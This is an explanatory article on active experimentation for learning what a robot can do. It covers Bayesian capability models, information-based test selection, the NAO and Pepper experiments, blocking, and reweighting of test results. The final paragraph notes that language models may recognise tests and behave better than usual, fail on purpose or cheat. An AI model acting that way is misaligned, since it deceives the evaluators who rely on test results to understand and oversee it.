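# Choosing informative tests to discover what a system can do

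## What does it mean to find out by experiment what a system can do?

Someone who buys a household robot does not know at first everything it can do, or in which rooms and with which objects it can do it. The owner can read the manual, watch the robot work for a few weeks, or test it, choosing each new test based on the results of earlier ones. This last method is active experimentation. Careful testing is tedious for a person, so researchers in robotics and machine learning have built programs that choose the tests.

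Such robots are now coming to market. 1X offers a humanoid called NEO for $20,000. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its chores but warns that it still needs help. In *NEO Home Robot*, 1X promises that NEO can open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day and will pick up new skills with use. A 1X expert can help remotely, at scheduled times, with tasks NEO cannot yet do alone. According to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X had not specified which functions would work without a human at launch. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoids for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. The service is a pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub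 your kitchen*.

A list of chores doesn't answer most of the owner's questions. Khadke and Veloso, in *Inferring Capabilities by Experimentation*, also start with an unfamiliar multipurpose robot in the home, and explain why looks and spec sheets are poor guides to what it can do. Two floor-cleaning robots, the Roomba and the Braava, look much alike, but only the Roomba can clean carpets and only the Braava can clean wet floors. How well a robot does a job also depends on its programming, which a buyer cannot see.

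### Tester, subject, situation, outcome, capability

The tester, which some papers call the learner, chooses the tests and learns from them. It can be a person, but in most of the research it is a program. The subject is the system whose capabilities the tester estimates. It is sometimes unclear what the subject includes. If a 1X employee helps the robot NEO through a remote link, a test of "NEO" may measure the robot alone or the robot together with its helper, and these are different subjects with different capabilities.

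A situation is the command the subject receives, together with the conditions under which it acts. The tester can set some of those conditions, such as which glass is in the dishwasher, but not others, such as the daylight in the kitchen. An outcome is the result of the subject's attempt, chosen from a list the tester wrote beforehand.

A capability, finally, is how likely each outcome is when the subject attempts a task in a given situation. One can write it down as a table with a row for every situation. Here is an invented one for a robot whose command is to take a glass from the dishwasher and put it on a shelf:

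| Situation | Glass on the shelf | Glass left in the rack | Glass dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry glass, lower shelf | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Wet glass, lower shelf | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dry glass, upper shelf | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Wet glass, upper shelf | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

A capability model is anything that supplies these probabilities for every situation. It does not have to be a literal table, but Khadke and Veloso used one when they taught a program to model a ball-kicking robot, among others.

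"Can the robot put away glasses?" has no good yes-or-no answer here, because the robot nearly always succeeds with a dry glass on the lower shelf but fails more often than not with a wet glass on the upper shelf. An overall success rate is little better. The four rows average 66%, which matches none of them and would change if the household washed more glasses by hand. The kind of failure also matters, since the owner can put away a glass left in the rack in a few seconds, but a dropped glass breaks. An owner who needs a yes or no can get one by setting a threshold, say 90% success, and seeing which rows pass, but can't recover the probabilities from a yes or no.

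The probabilities also change what a single test can prove. Some early programs worked in a world without them. *Learning by Experimentation* (Carbonell and Gil, 1990) describes PRODIGY, a planning program that tries to make a telescope mirror from a glass blank. It coats the glass with aluminium and then tries to polish it, but the polishing fails and its rules can't explain why. As an experiment, it cleans and polishes a second blank, identical except for the missing coat. This time the polishing works, and the program adds a rule that coated glass cannot be polished. Two runs are enough because, in PRODIGY's world, the same action under the same conditions always has the same result.

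The inference breaks down with a real robot because sensors and motors are noisy. Suppose a robot drops a wet glass and then shelves a dry one. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten, whether the glass is wet or dry, would produce that pair of results 9% of the time. The tester therefore needs repeated runs, and repeating one row of the table leaves fewer runs for the others. Four rows are manageable, but adding three shapes of glass and two levels of light would raise the number to 24.

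### Watching, random testing and choosing

In passive observation, the tester learns from whatever situations come up. This takes no extra work, but in an ordinary month a system in a kitchen might handle two hundred dry plates and one wet wine glass. The tester would then be very sure about plates but know little about wet glasses. Owners also soon stop asking for things that went wrong once, so the tester gets no more evidence about them.

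Random testing means running tests drawn by chance from a list. Rare situations are now tested too, since 48 runs across 24 rows give each row two runs on average. But the draw doesn't depend on earlier results, so a row in which the robot has succeeded ten times out of ten is as likely to come up next as a row nobody has tried.

In active experimentation, the tester uses the results so far to choose the next test. A plan fixed in advance does not count, even if an expert wrote it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) call such a plan static in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the statistical theory. They consider it usually less effective than an adaptive plan because its later tests cannot use the earlier results.

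Studies often fail to distinguish passive observation from random testing. Khadke and Veloso treat passive observation as equivalent to picking situations at random, and use random picking as the baseline for their active tester. This is convenient in a laboratory, where there is no month of household life to record. But random picking covers the possible situations far more evenly than everyday life does, so the active tester's advantage over random picking does not measure its advantage over passive observation.

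A method's measured advantage can depend greatly on what it is compared with. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a "robot scientist" that chose and ran its own laboratory experiments on yeast metabolism. It cut costs a hundredfold compared with running randomly generated experiments, but cut the cost of materials only threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment.

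### Putting numbers on uncertainty

To choose tests by their results, a program must express its uncertainty in numbers. It can do this mostly with four ideas from probability theory.

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Every row of the table above is a distribution. For the dry glass on the lower shelf, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.

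The tester does not know the true rows but has beliefs about them, which are also probabilities. The prior is the tester's belief before a test result, and the posterior is its belief afterwards. Suppose the tester has narrowed a robot's success rate at watering a hanging plant to two candidates, 0.9 (reliable) and 0.5 (unreliable), and thinks them equally likely. If the robot waters the plant without a spill, the posterior probability that it is reliable is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If it fails, that probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. A failure changes the tester's belief more than a success does because a reliable robot rarely fails.

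Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a distribution with probabilities p, the formula is

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the outcomes and the natural logarithm makes the unit a "nat". A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the highest possible with two outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero. The formula works equally well on beliefs. The tester who gave the two candidates equal odds began with 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the robot, and after the successful watering has 0.652. Rainforth and colleagues define the information gain of a result as this fall in entropy from prior to posterior, here 0.041 nats.

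A tester should choose tests that reduce the entropy of their belief about what the robot can do, which is easy to confuse with the entropy of a test's outcome. If the tester already knows that the robot waters the plant successfully half the time, the outcome of the next run has maximum entropy, because it is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. But the tester's belief has zero entropy, so the run teaches them nothing about the robot's capability.

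KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here P is the true distribution, Q is the tester's model, and p and q are the probabilities they give to the same outcome. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal, and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the model treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.368 nats. If instead the coin is fair and the model expects heads nine times in ten, it is 0.511 nats. The divergence is larger for a model that is confident in the wrong place than for one that is too cautious, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. Khadke and Veloso use it to check how close a learned capability model has come to the true one.

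KL divergence can also measure how far a test result moves the tester's beliefs, including shifts that the fall in entropy misses. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that the plant-watering robot is the reliable one and then sees it fail. The tester's belief drops to 64%, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.652 nats, so by the entropy measure the tester has lost information. But the failure was informative, and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.238 nats. The two measures differ only for single results. Rainforth and colleagues note that they are equal when averaged over all the results a test might have.

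### Where the method comes from

The oldest ancestor is optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements will determine an unknown quantity in the fewest runs. Kirstine Smith worked out such designs for fitting polynomial curves in 1918. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts that Lindley brought in information theory in 1956, comparing experiments by how much the experimenter could expect to learn from each. Machine learning researchers took up the idea as active learning. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, objected that most research in their field "treats the learner as a passive recipient of data", and used optimal design to let the learner pick its own examples. In a toy example from Settles, with 400 points from two overlapping groups, a program given the labels of 30 random points classified the rest with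 an accuracy of 0.7, while one that chose its 30 points reached 0.9. Artificial intelligence had a separate line of "learning by experimentation" programs, including PRODIGY's mirror-making, which chose their own experiments but did not use probabilities. Gil (1994), in a later paper also titled *Learning by Experimentation*, built a system called EXPO that ran experiments to repair gaps in a planner's knowledge. Gil stated that EXPO needed deterministic actions and reliable observations whenever it asked for them. Robots meet neither condition, and Khadke and Veloso say their work is meant to fill that gap.

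### The basic loop

Active experimentation repeats five steps:

1. The tester holds beliefs about the subject, in the form of a prior over the possible capability models.
2. It chooses a test, using some rule that scores the candidates by how much it expects to learn from each.
3. It runs the test: it sets the conditions it controls, gives the command and lets the subject act.
4. It records the result, including any conditions that it did not set. Light from the window may turn out to matter.
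5. It updates its beliefs. The posterior becomes the prior for the next round, and the tester goes back to choosing.

In the plant-watering case, suppose the robot succeeds twice and then fails. If the tester began with even odds, its belief that the robot is reliable goes from 0.50 to 0.64, to 0.76, and then down to 0.39. The tester now leans towards "unreliable", even though the robot succeeded in two of three tries, because the only candidate success rates were 0.9 and 0.5, and two out of three is closer to what a 0.5 robot would do.

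If the robot's true success rate were 0.7, neither of the tester's candidates would fit, and no number of runs would lead the tester to the right answer, because the update only moves belief among the possibilities in the prior. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method is only as good as the match between the model and the process that produces the data, and that rules of thumb may choose better tests where nobody can build an accurate model. The loop also has no built-in end. Khadke and Veloso's program, for example, stops after a number of experiments fixed in advance.

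## How does a tester build a model of an unfamiliar robot?

Khadke and Veloso, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, presented a complete example of the loop at a conference in June 2018. Their tester starts from a rough guess about which conditions matter and ends with a table of probabilities like the one for the dishwasher robot. They tried it on two humanoid robots, a small one called NAO that kicked a ball and a larger one called Pepper that picked objects off a table.

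### The capability model

Khadke and Veloso write the capability model as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from ball size to kick direction means that the direction may depend on the size. Each variable with incoming arrows has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of the variables that point to it. For ball kicking, the variables are these:

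| Variable | Role | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Direction the tester asks for | Command | Left, middle, right |
| Position of the ball relative to the robot | Command | Left side, middle, right side |
| Turf | Context | Grass, synthetic, sand |
| Size of the ball | Context | Small, large |
| Colour of the ball | Attribute | Yellow, orange |
| Direction the ball goes | Outcome | Left, middle, right, none |

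The context is the set of outside conditions that the model includes. Attributes are other conditions that might matter but that the tester leaves out at first. The tester always controls the commands, and here it also controls the size of the ball, but it can't choose the turf the robot stands on.

Leaving attributes out keeps the table small. The commands and the context make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 situations. Each has four possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to one, so the tester must learn three numbers per situation, or 162 in total. Adding ball colour would double that to 324, and the extra work would be wasted if the robot ignores colour.

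The outcome "none" covers several failures. The robot may swing and miss, fail to detect the ball, or lack the skill to kick. A coach who only wants to know whether to field the robot doesn't need to distinguish these failures, but someone repairing it would need a longer list of outcomes.

### Where the first guess comes from

The conference paper assumes that the tester can tell from a robot's looks which tasks are worth testing. *What Can This Robot Do?* (Khadke, 2018), a master's thesis on the same project, describes a method for this. A program compares a picture of the new robot with four reference robots whose skills are known, and proposes the skills of the closest match. A robot that looks like NAO is tested on kicking and picking things up, and one that looks like a Parrot AR drone is tested on flying. Khadke trained the program on a collection of 150 images of drones, humanoids,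 service robots and manipulator arms. For 86% of the images held back from training, the closest reference robot was in the right category. Robots in the same category can have different skills, so the match is only a starting point.

A robot's appearance is less helpful for guessing which conditions matter. If a robot recognises a ball by its size and shape, it won't recognise a ball of the wrong size. The same robot with different software might use colour and shape, and then size wouldn't matter. Khadke therefore has a person suggest the conditions, and ran a survey to test how well people do this. Participants watched videos of two or three attempts by each robot, then answered questions such as whether Pepper could pick up any object weighing less than a pound.

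Many of them rightly expected NAO to have trouble on some kinds of turf, since NAO robots walk badly on soft ground. But many also thought Pepper could lift anything under a pound, when it struggles with half a pound. Many wrongly doubted that it could use either arm reliably, because the video showed only the right one. The tester therefore needs a way to correct the list of conditions as well as the probabilities.

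### The program, line by line

The whole method fits in 18 lines of pseudocode. The right-hand column below works through an invented example of one kick. The robot can see only small balls, and the tester's model does not yet include ball size.

| Lines | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Draws the network from prior knowledge, notes which variables it controls, and sets a prior over the probabilities | Commanded direction and ball position point to the observed direction |
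| 4–6 | Opens an empty list of situations seen, starts a tally of outcomes for each attribute value, and sets the counter to zero | Nothing seen yet |
| 7–9 | Starts a new experiment if any remain, and clears the list of attributes to add | Experiment 1 |
| 10 | Chooses the most informative settings for the variables it controls | Ball on the left side, kick to the right |
| 11 | Draws a value for each attribute by chance | Large, yellow |
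| 12 | Runs the experiment and records the result | The robot stands still: "none" |
| 13–14 | Adds the situation to its list and updates its beliefs and its tally | "None" becomes more likely for "left side, kick right" |
| 15–16 | Checks whether the outcome seems to depend on any attribute | Too few kicks to tell |
| 17 | Adds any attribute that passes the check to the network | No change |
| 18 | Returns the network and the final beliefs once the experiments run out | |

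Line 10 makes the experimentation active. For each possible setting, the tester works out how wrong its model is likely to be after the test, averaged over the possible results, and chooses the setting with the lowest expected error. Khadke and Veloso took this rule from Tong and Koller's *Active Learning for Parameter Estimation in Bayesian Networks*. With three directions, three positions and two ball sizes, the tester would compare 18 settings before each kick.

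Line 11, by contrast, picks the attributes at random. If the tester used large balls only when it asked for kicks to the left, and the robot failed, the tester could not tell whether the size or the direction caused the failures. Random draws spread both sizes over all the commands, so a difference in results between small and large balls in the same situation must come from the size, from another condition that happened to vary with it, or from luck.

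The update in line 14 changes the tester's beliefs about only one row of the table. After a kick from the left side, the tester has learned nothing about kicks from the right, however similar the two may be. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but every row needs its own tests.

The tester ends with a range of beliefs about each probability. It averages those beliefs to get a single table that a person can use.

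### NAO kicks a ball

A model of an unfamiliar robot is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Khadke and Veloso got round this by programming NAO with a table of probabilities, then using KL divergence to measure how close the tester's table came to it. *What Can This Robot Do?* (Khadke and Veloso, 2017), an early version of the study, explains that the table imitated a right-footed player. Khadke and Veloso had in mind tryouts for a robot football team, in which a coach tests players it has never seen.

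The comparison between chosen and random tests used one ball on synthetic turf, leaving nine possible situations from three directions and three positions. In each experiment, the tester picked a situation, and NAO tried to kick in a direction drawn at random from the table programmed for that situation. The real robot also made errors, so the ball sometimes went somewhere else.

The tester that chose its situations got close to the programmed table sooner than the one that picked them at random. Khadke and Veloso show this in a pair of curves and say that the active approach "converged faster", but they do not say how many fewer experiments it needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) later reported a figure for a robot arm: chosen tests typically matched random testing's best error with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of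 100.

This comparison used random picking in place of passive observation, and each of the nine situations was equally likely, so none was rare. Tong and Koller found that the benefit of choosing tests depends on how much it helps the tester reach rare events. Choosing could therefore have a larger advantage over real passive observation than the curves show.

NAO's own mistakes also complicate the measure. The tester learns from what the robot does, but its model's error is measured against what the robot was programmed to do. Suppose the programmed table has the ball go left 90% of the time and to the middle 10%, and one in ten of the intended left kicks strays to the middle. The true figures are then 81% and 19%, and a tester that learned them perfectly would still show an error of 0.03 nats in that row. This affects both testers, so it doesn't overturn the comparison, but the curves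 need not fall to zero even for a perfect learner.

### Finding the conditions left out

For the next experiment, Khadke and Veloso programmed NAO to see balls of any colour but only one size. The robot didn't kick balls of the other size. The tester's first model left out both size and colour, so the tester had to discover that size mattered.

The robot reliably kicks balls of one size but fails with the other. If half the balls are the wrong size, it fails about half the time, and a model that leaves out ball size can only represent it as an unreliable player.

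To find such a condition, the tester asks how much less uncertain the outcome becomes once it knows the value of an attribute. It works this out separately for each situation:

I = H(outcome) − Σ P(a) H(outcome given a)

R = I / min(H(outcome), H(attribute))

Here H is entropy, a stands for each value of the attribute, and P(a) is how often that value came up. I is the mutual information, the average fall in the outcome's entropy when the tester learns the attribute's value. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies puts R on a scale from 0, where the attribute makes no difference, to 1. If R exceeds a threshold in even one situation, the tester adds the attribute to the model.

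One example is a robot that sees only small balls. When asked to kick left, it kicks a small ball left 90% of the time and to the middle 10%, but never kicks a large one. If half the balls are large, the outcome has an entropy of 0.856 nats. Once the tester knows the size, the entropy is 0.325 for a small ball and zero for a large one, or 0.163 on average. The difference is 0.693 nats, which is also the entropy of the ball size, so R for size is 1. Ball colour makes no difference, so R for colour would be close to zero with enough kicks.

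With few kicks, luck can produce a high R. Suppose a robot kicks correctly three times in four regardless of the ball's colour, and the tester has seen four kicks with each colour in one situation. If all four yellow kicks succeed and only two of the orange ones do, R is 0.38. This split, with either colour ahead, happens 13% of the time. The tester runs the same check for every attribute in every situation, and a single false positive is enough to add a useless condition. The tester therefore ignores any attribute value that it has not seen a minimum number of times in the situation.

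In the NAO experiment, the check correctly led the tester to add ball size to its model. The tester then reset its probabilities and started learning again with the larger table, so its error jumped before falling. Another tester, which had ball size in its model from the start, ended closer to the truth than the first had been before the correction. After the correction, the two learned at almost the same rate.

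Khadke and Veloso then simulated a robot for which both ball size and turf mattered and the tester knew about neither. The more conditions were missing, the more experiments the tester needed to find them all, and each condition was harder to find than the one before.

The cause is a conflict between the tester's two jobs. To learn the probabilities, it spreads its tests and avoids repeating situations. To notice a missing condition, it needs many repeats of the same situation with different values of the attribute. If it must see each of three turfs five times in one situation to judge whether turf matters, it needs at least 15 kicks in that situation. A tester that spreads its kicks evenly over nine situations needs about 130 before any situation has had 15. Adding ball size doubles the number of situations to 18 and raises the total to about 250 kicks. A tester that repeated one situation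 might need only 15 or 20, but it would miss a turf effect that appeared only in other situations.

The check also covers only one attribute at a time. If a robot detects only small yellow balls and large orange ones, it misses half of the small balls, half of the large ones, and half of each colour. R is then zero for both attributes, even though size and colour together determine whether the robot detects a ball.

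Khadke later added the reverse step of dropping conditions that don't matter. The tester drops a condition only if R stays below a second threshold in every situation, because a condition that matters in even one situation is worth keeping. Khadke tried this on a simulated robot that could reliably pick up small, light balls and boxes. The tester began with a model that included the object's irrelevant pose and surface finish but left out its shape, size and weight, which all mattered. The tester reached the right model in about 93% of 60 runs. It sometimes added a useless condition along the way, even when it had started with the right ones.

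The thesis also covers conditions that vary continuously, such as weight. The tester begins by treating all weights as one range. It then tries a cut midway between each pair of neighbouring weights it has tested and keeps the cut that most reduces its uncertainty about the outcome, if the reduction is large enough. For a simulated robot that could lift only objects under half a pound, the right cut was at half a pound. When Khadke combined this method with choosing tests and adding and dropping conditions, the tester got the whole model right in almost 80% of runs. In the rest, it kept a useless condition, missed one that mattered or cut the weights in the wrong place.

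### A score for each context

A finished capability model can hold dozens of probabilities, and an owner may only want to know where the robot works well. Khadke and Veloso boil the table down to one score per context, such as "large ball on grass". They first write down how an ideal robot would behave, which for kicking means that the ball always goes in the commanded direction. The mismatch is the KL divergence of the learned probabilities from this ideal, averaged over all the commands. Then

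score = 1 / (1 + mismatch)

Because the ideal robot always succeeds, the divergence for a single command depends only on the real robot's probability of success, p, and equals −ln p. With one command, the scores run as follows:

| Probability of success | Mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.905 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.303 |

The score is easy to misread as a success rate. It is close to the success rate for good robots but much higher for bad ones. For example, a robot that succeeds one time in ten scores 0.30.

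With several commands, one combination that almost always fails lowers the score a lot. Suppose a robot obeys eight of the nine combinations of direction and position 99% of the time and the ninth only 1% of the time. Its average success rate is 88%, but its score is 0.66. A robot that succeeded 88% of the time at all nine would score 0.89. The score suits an owner who needs every command to work, but it also penalizes a robot for failing at a kick it will never have to make.

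The score also doesn't reflect how the robot fails. A dishwasher robot that leaves half the glasses in the rack gets the same score as one that drops half of them on the floor.

### Pepper clears a table

In the last experiment, Khadke and Veloso put the score to practical use. They programmed Pepper to pick up balls, boxes and cylinders with either arm. Each shape came in two sizes and two weights, which made 12 types of object. They ran two trials of 70 experiments each and called a type "favourable" if its score was above a threshold at the end of both trials.

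Seventy experiments are not many for 24 combinations of object and arm. If the tester spread them evenly, each type of object got about six attempts per trial. An object that Pepper can pick up only half the time would succeed in at least five of six attempts 11% of the time, so a single trial could easily mislabel a type or two. Running two trials is a good idea because such an object would do that well in both only about 1% of the time.

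Pepper then helped a person clear a cluttered table. The person left four objects for the robot and removed the rest. The robot had up to three tries at each object. The person picked the four objects at random in five runs and picked only favourable types in another five.

| Objects left for Pepper | Cleared, out of 4 | Tries used, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 1.8 ± 0.98 | 8.8 ± 1.7 |
| Favourable types | 3.4 ± 0.49 | 6.6 ± 1.2 |

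Five runs per setting is a small sample, but the results hardly overlap. The averages and spreads imply that Pepper cleared three or four objects in every run with favourable types and at most three in any run with random ones. Over all the runs, it succeeded in 17 of 33 tries with favourable objects and 9 of 44 with random ones. Because only about half of its tries succeeded even with favourable objects, Pepper needed its second and third tries to do well.

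The experiment shows that a capability model can help a person divide up work with a robot. It doesn't show whether choosing the tests helped, because Khadke and Veloso didn't compare Pepper's model with one learned from 140 random tests. They also didn't compare it with a person's best guess, though the survey suggests that people would have left Pepper some objects that were too heavy for it.

### What the method leaves unsolved

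Khadke and Veloso assume that every test takes the same effort, which they acknowledge may be far from reality. Asking NAO to kick left instead of right takes no extra effort, but moving it from synthetic turf to sand means carrying it to another pitch. A tester that ignores this difference may switch back and forth for tiny gains in information. To avoid this, *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) marks down a test's expected information gain according to the effort of switching to it.

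The tester also depends on its list of attributes. If the robot fails because of glare from a window and nobody listed lighting, the cause will never show up in R, and the failures will look random. Khadke suggests that a robot's spec sheet, which gives limits such as the field of view, could help the tester start from a better model, but leaves open how to use it. Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, might help with that first guess. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) gave such models a short description of a robot and found that they rarely attributed abilities to it that it lacked but often missed abilities it had.

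Another open problem is that a robot can learn to overcome some of its limits but not others. Pepper might learn a new grip and hold a shape it used to drop, but practice won't strengthen its motors. Khadke and Veloso would like the tester to distinguish these two kinds of limit and experiment accordingly. At present it counts an old failure as heavily as a new one, so if a software update taught Pepper to grip cylinders, the tester would need many successes before its table reflected the change.

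## Which conditions can the tester set, and what is done about the rest?

Any tester controls some conditions and has to accept others. Khadke and Veloso's tester chose the direction of every kick but not the turf the NAO robot stood on. Someone testing a robot that carries dishes from the table to the sink can choose the dishes and pour water on the floor, but can't control whether the day is cloudy.

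### Four ways to treat a condition

A tester can set a condition, hold it fixed, assign it by chance or record whatever value occurs. For the floor that the dish-carrying robot crosses, which may be dry or wet, the choice looks like this:

| Treatment | What the tester does | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Decides before each run whether the floor is dry or wet | How the robot does on each floor, with as many runs on each as the tester likes |
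| Hold fixed | Runs every test on a dry floor | How the robot does on a dry floor, and nothing about wet ones |
| Assign by chance | Flips a coin before each run and wets the floor on heads | Whether water makes a difference, since only luck could link it to some other condition |
| Record | Notes the state of the floor as it finds it | How the robot did on the floors that turned up, and how often each kind turned up |

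A tester can also combine these treatments. It might decide on ten dry runs and ten wet ones, then shuffle their order.

Holding a condition fixed removes one source of variation, which makes other effects easier to see, but the effect of that condition stays unknown. Khadke and Veloso compared chosen and random tests on synthetic turf only, so their results don't show how NAO would kick on sand. They did this knowingly, and a reader can allow for it. A fixed condition that the tester hasn't noticed, such as a laboratory's even lighting, is worse, because nobody knows that the results might not apply elsewhere.

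Recording works only for conditions that vary while the tester is watching. If the floor is wet one time in ten, collecting 20 wet runs takes about 200 runs. The floor may also be wet mostly after dinner, when the light is poor, and then the record alone won't show whether the water or the poor light made the robot slip. A tester that can see the floor before a run starts can at least wait until it is wet. *Randomized Complete Block Designs*, a set of course notes from the University of Texas, calls such conditions "moderately controllable (by choosing rather than adjusting)".

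### Blocking and randomising

Statisticians call a condition a nuisance factor if it can affect the result but isn't what the experiment is about. *Randomized block designs*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a rule of thumb for handling these factors: "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot."

Blocking means dividing the tests into groups within which the nuisance factor stays the same, and trying every value of the interesting condition in each group. In the handbook's example, engineers compare four dosages of a material implanted in silicon wafers, using three wafers per dosage. The wafers then go through a furnace, whose conditions differ from run to run. Ideally all 12 would share one run, but production wafers have priority and only a few experimental ones fit. It is better to use three furnace runs, each with one wafer of every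 dosage, than to give each wafer its own run in random order, because differences between runs would then blur the comparison of dosages.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Each measurement is the sum of four parts:

measurement = overall average + effect of the dosage + effect of the furnace run + random error

When the engineers compare two wafers from the same run, the furnace effect cancels. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 units for furnace effects and 1 unit for random error. With 12 separate runs, the difference between the averages of two dosages has a standard error of 1.83 units. Blocking reduces this to 0.82 units. Without blocks, the engineers would need five times as many wafers to get the same precision.

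For a robot, the day can serve the same role as the furnace run. If a tester tries all the glasses on Monday and all the plates on Tuesday, and the robot drops more plates, the cause could be the plates or something about Tuesday. Trying both on each day separates these two explanations. The tester also shuffles the order within each day, so that the same objects aren't always tested last, when the battery is low.

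The battery still affects the results, but shuffling turns what might have been a steady error in one direction into scatter, which averages out over many runs. This works even for conditions nobody has thought of, so the University of Texas notes recommend it for those. For conditions an experimenter can measure but not control, the notes recommend analysis of covariance, which corrects the results for the recorded values.

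In the furnace arithmetic, the engineers assume that a bad run affects every dosage equally. With only one wafer per dosage in each run, they can't tell whether a dosage reacted badly to a particular run or the result was ordinary error. This is a serious restriction for a capability model, which is built partly to find such combinations. For example, a robot may drop wet glasses only when it reaches for the upper shelf, and the tester has to repeat each combination to find that out.

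### Conditions that only a test can control

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) notes that a self-driving car controls its speed and steering but not the weather or the other drivers. Someone testing the car on a closed track could control both, with sprinklers and hired drivers. Whether a condition is controllable therefore depends on who is trying to control it and where.

Manufacturers make use of this. They distinguish control factors, which they decide, from noise factors, which vary once customers have the product. In a cake-mix example from NIST, the maker decides the amounts of flour, shortening and egg, while the temperature and baking time are noise. In a test kitchen, though, the maker can set the oven too. Eight recipes, each baked at two temperatures and for two lengths of time, make 32 cakes. These are the scores of two of the recipes:

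| Recipe | Cooler, shorter | Hotter, shorter | Cooler, longer | Hotter, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flour, less shortening and egg | 2.2 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| More of all three | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The flour-heavy recipe produced the highest score of all 32 cakes, and a maker who tested only at the hotter, longer oven setting would have picked it. The other recipe did better at the remaining three settings, and its score hardly depends on how the customer sets the oven. The maker can discover this by varying the oven setting during tests, just as a robot's tester can spill water on purpose instead of waiting for an accident.

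### Planning around what the environment supplies

Some conditions stay out of reach even in a test. In Khadke's version of the method, each of these either keeps one value throughout or takes a value from the environment in every experiment. If it can change, the tester is choosing only part of the situation and doesn't know exactly which test it will get. Tong and Koller's answer is to average over the possibilities:

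value of a test = Σ P(e | test) × value(test, e)

Here e is a value the environment may supply, P(e | test) is the probability the tester assigns to e, and value(test, e) is how much the tester would learn if e occurred.

Suppose the tester can send the robot through the kitchen or the hall but can't wet either floor. In each room it has seen 20 runs on a dry floor, 19 of them successful. It has seen none on a wet floor and considers every success rate there equally likely. It values a run by how much it should lower the model's expected error, measured as KL divergence. By that measure a run on a wet floor is worth 0.057 nats and one on a dry floor about 0.001. If the kitchen floor is wet 30% of the time and the hall floor 5%, the averages are:

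| Test | Expected value in nats |
|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.30 × 0.057 + 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.018 |
| Hall | 0.05 × 0.057 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.004 |

The tester should choose the kitchen because it is more likely to find a wet floor there. If it misjudges how often the floors are wet, it may pick the less useful room. It will still learn correctly from the run, because it updates the row for the floor it actually found.

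Controlling a few conditions can be enough to make chosen tests more informative than random ones. On Alarm, a standard test network of 37 variables, Tong and Koller's program controlled only three and still got substantially closer to the true probabilities than random sampling did. The benefit also depended on how much the controlled variables could influence the ones the program was learning about.

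### From test results to everyday use

If a tester pours water on the floor before half of its runs, it will find the floor wet in half of them, however often the household's floor is normally wet. Tong and Koller account for this in their update. When the program sets a condition itself, it doesn't use that test to update its beliefs about how often the condition occurs, or about the variables that influence it. If rain wets the hall floor, for instance, a tester that picks days when the floor is wet will see more rain than the household normally gets.

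A single pass rate depends on how often each condition occurs in the tests. Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time on dry floors and 40% of the time on wet ones. If the tester splits the runs evenly between the two, the pass rate is 67.5%. In a home where the floor is dry 90% of the time, the robot would succeed in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of its attempts. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes that home. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the success rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in real use, then adds up the results. This is called reweighting.

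The tester has to get those frequencies elsewhere, for instance by recording the state of the floor for a few weeks without testing the robot. Tong and Koller's program can also leave a condition unset and let it vary naturally. A mistake in the frequencies makes the estimated success rate wrong. If the floor is actually wet 30% of the time rather than 10%, the robot's success rate in that home is 78.5%.

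With 100 tests split evenly between dry and wet floors, the estimate of the home's overall rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Running 90 of the tests on dry floors would reduce that only slightly, to 2.6 points. It would also leave just ten runs on wet floors, which would raise the standard error of the wet-floor estimate from 7 points to 15. The results of the even split are also easier to reuse for a home with wetter floors.

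Reweighting can't supply results for a condition that nobody tested. It also fails if the tested condition differs from the real one, as when the tester uses clean water but the household spills cooking oil.

### When the subject can tell it is under test

Every test run shares one condition, which is that it is a test. A dish-carrying robot probably behaves the same way in ordinary use. But many language models, which are AI systems that work with text, can tell a test from ordinary use, and some may behave differently because of it. A model might behave better than usual, fail on purpose or look for a way to cheat. Because this condition is the same in every run, the tester cannot tell from the test results alone what effect it has.

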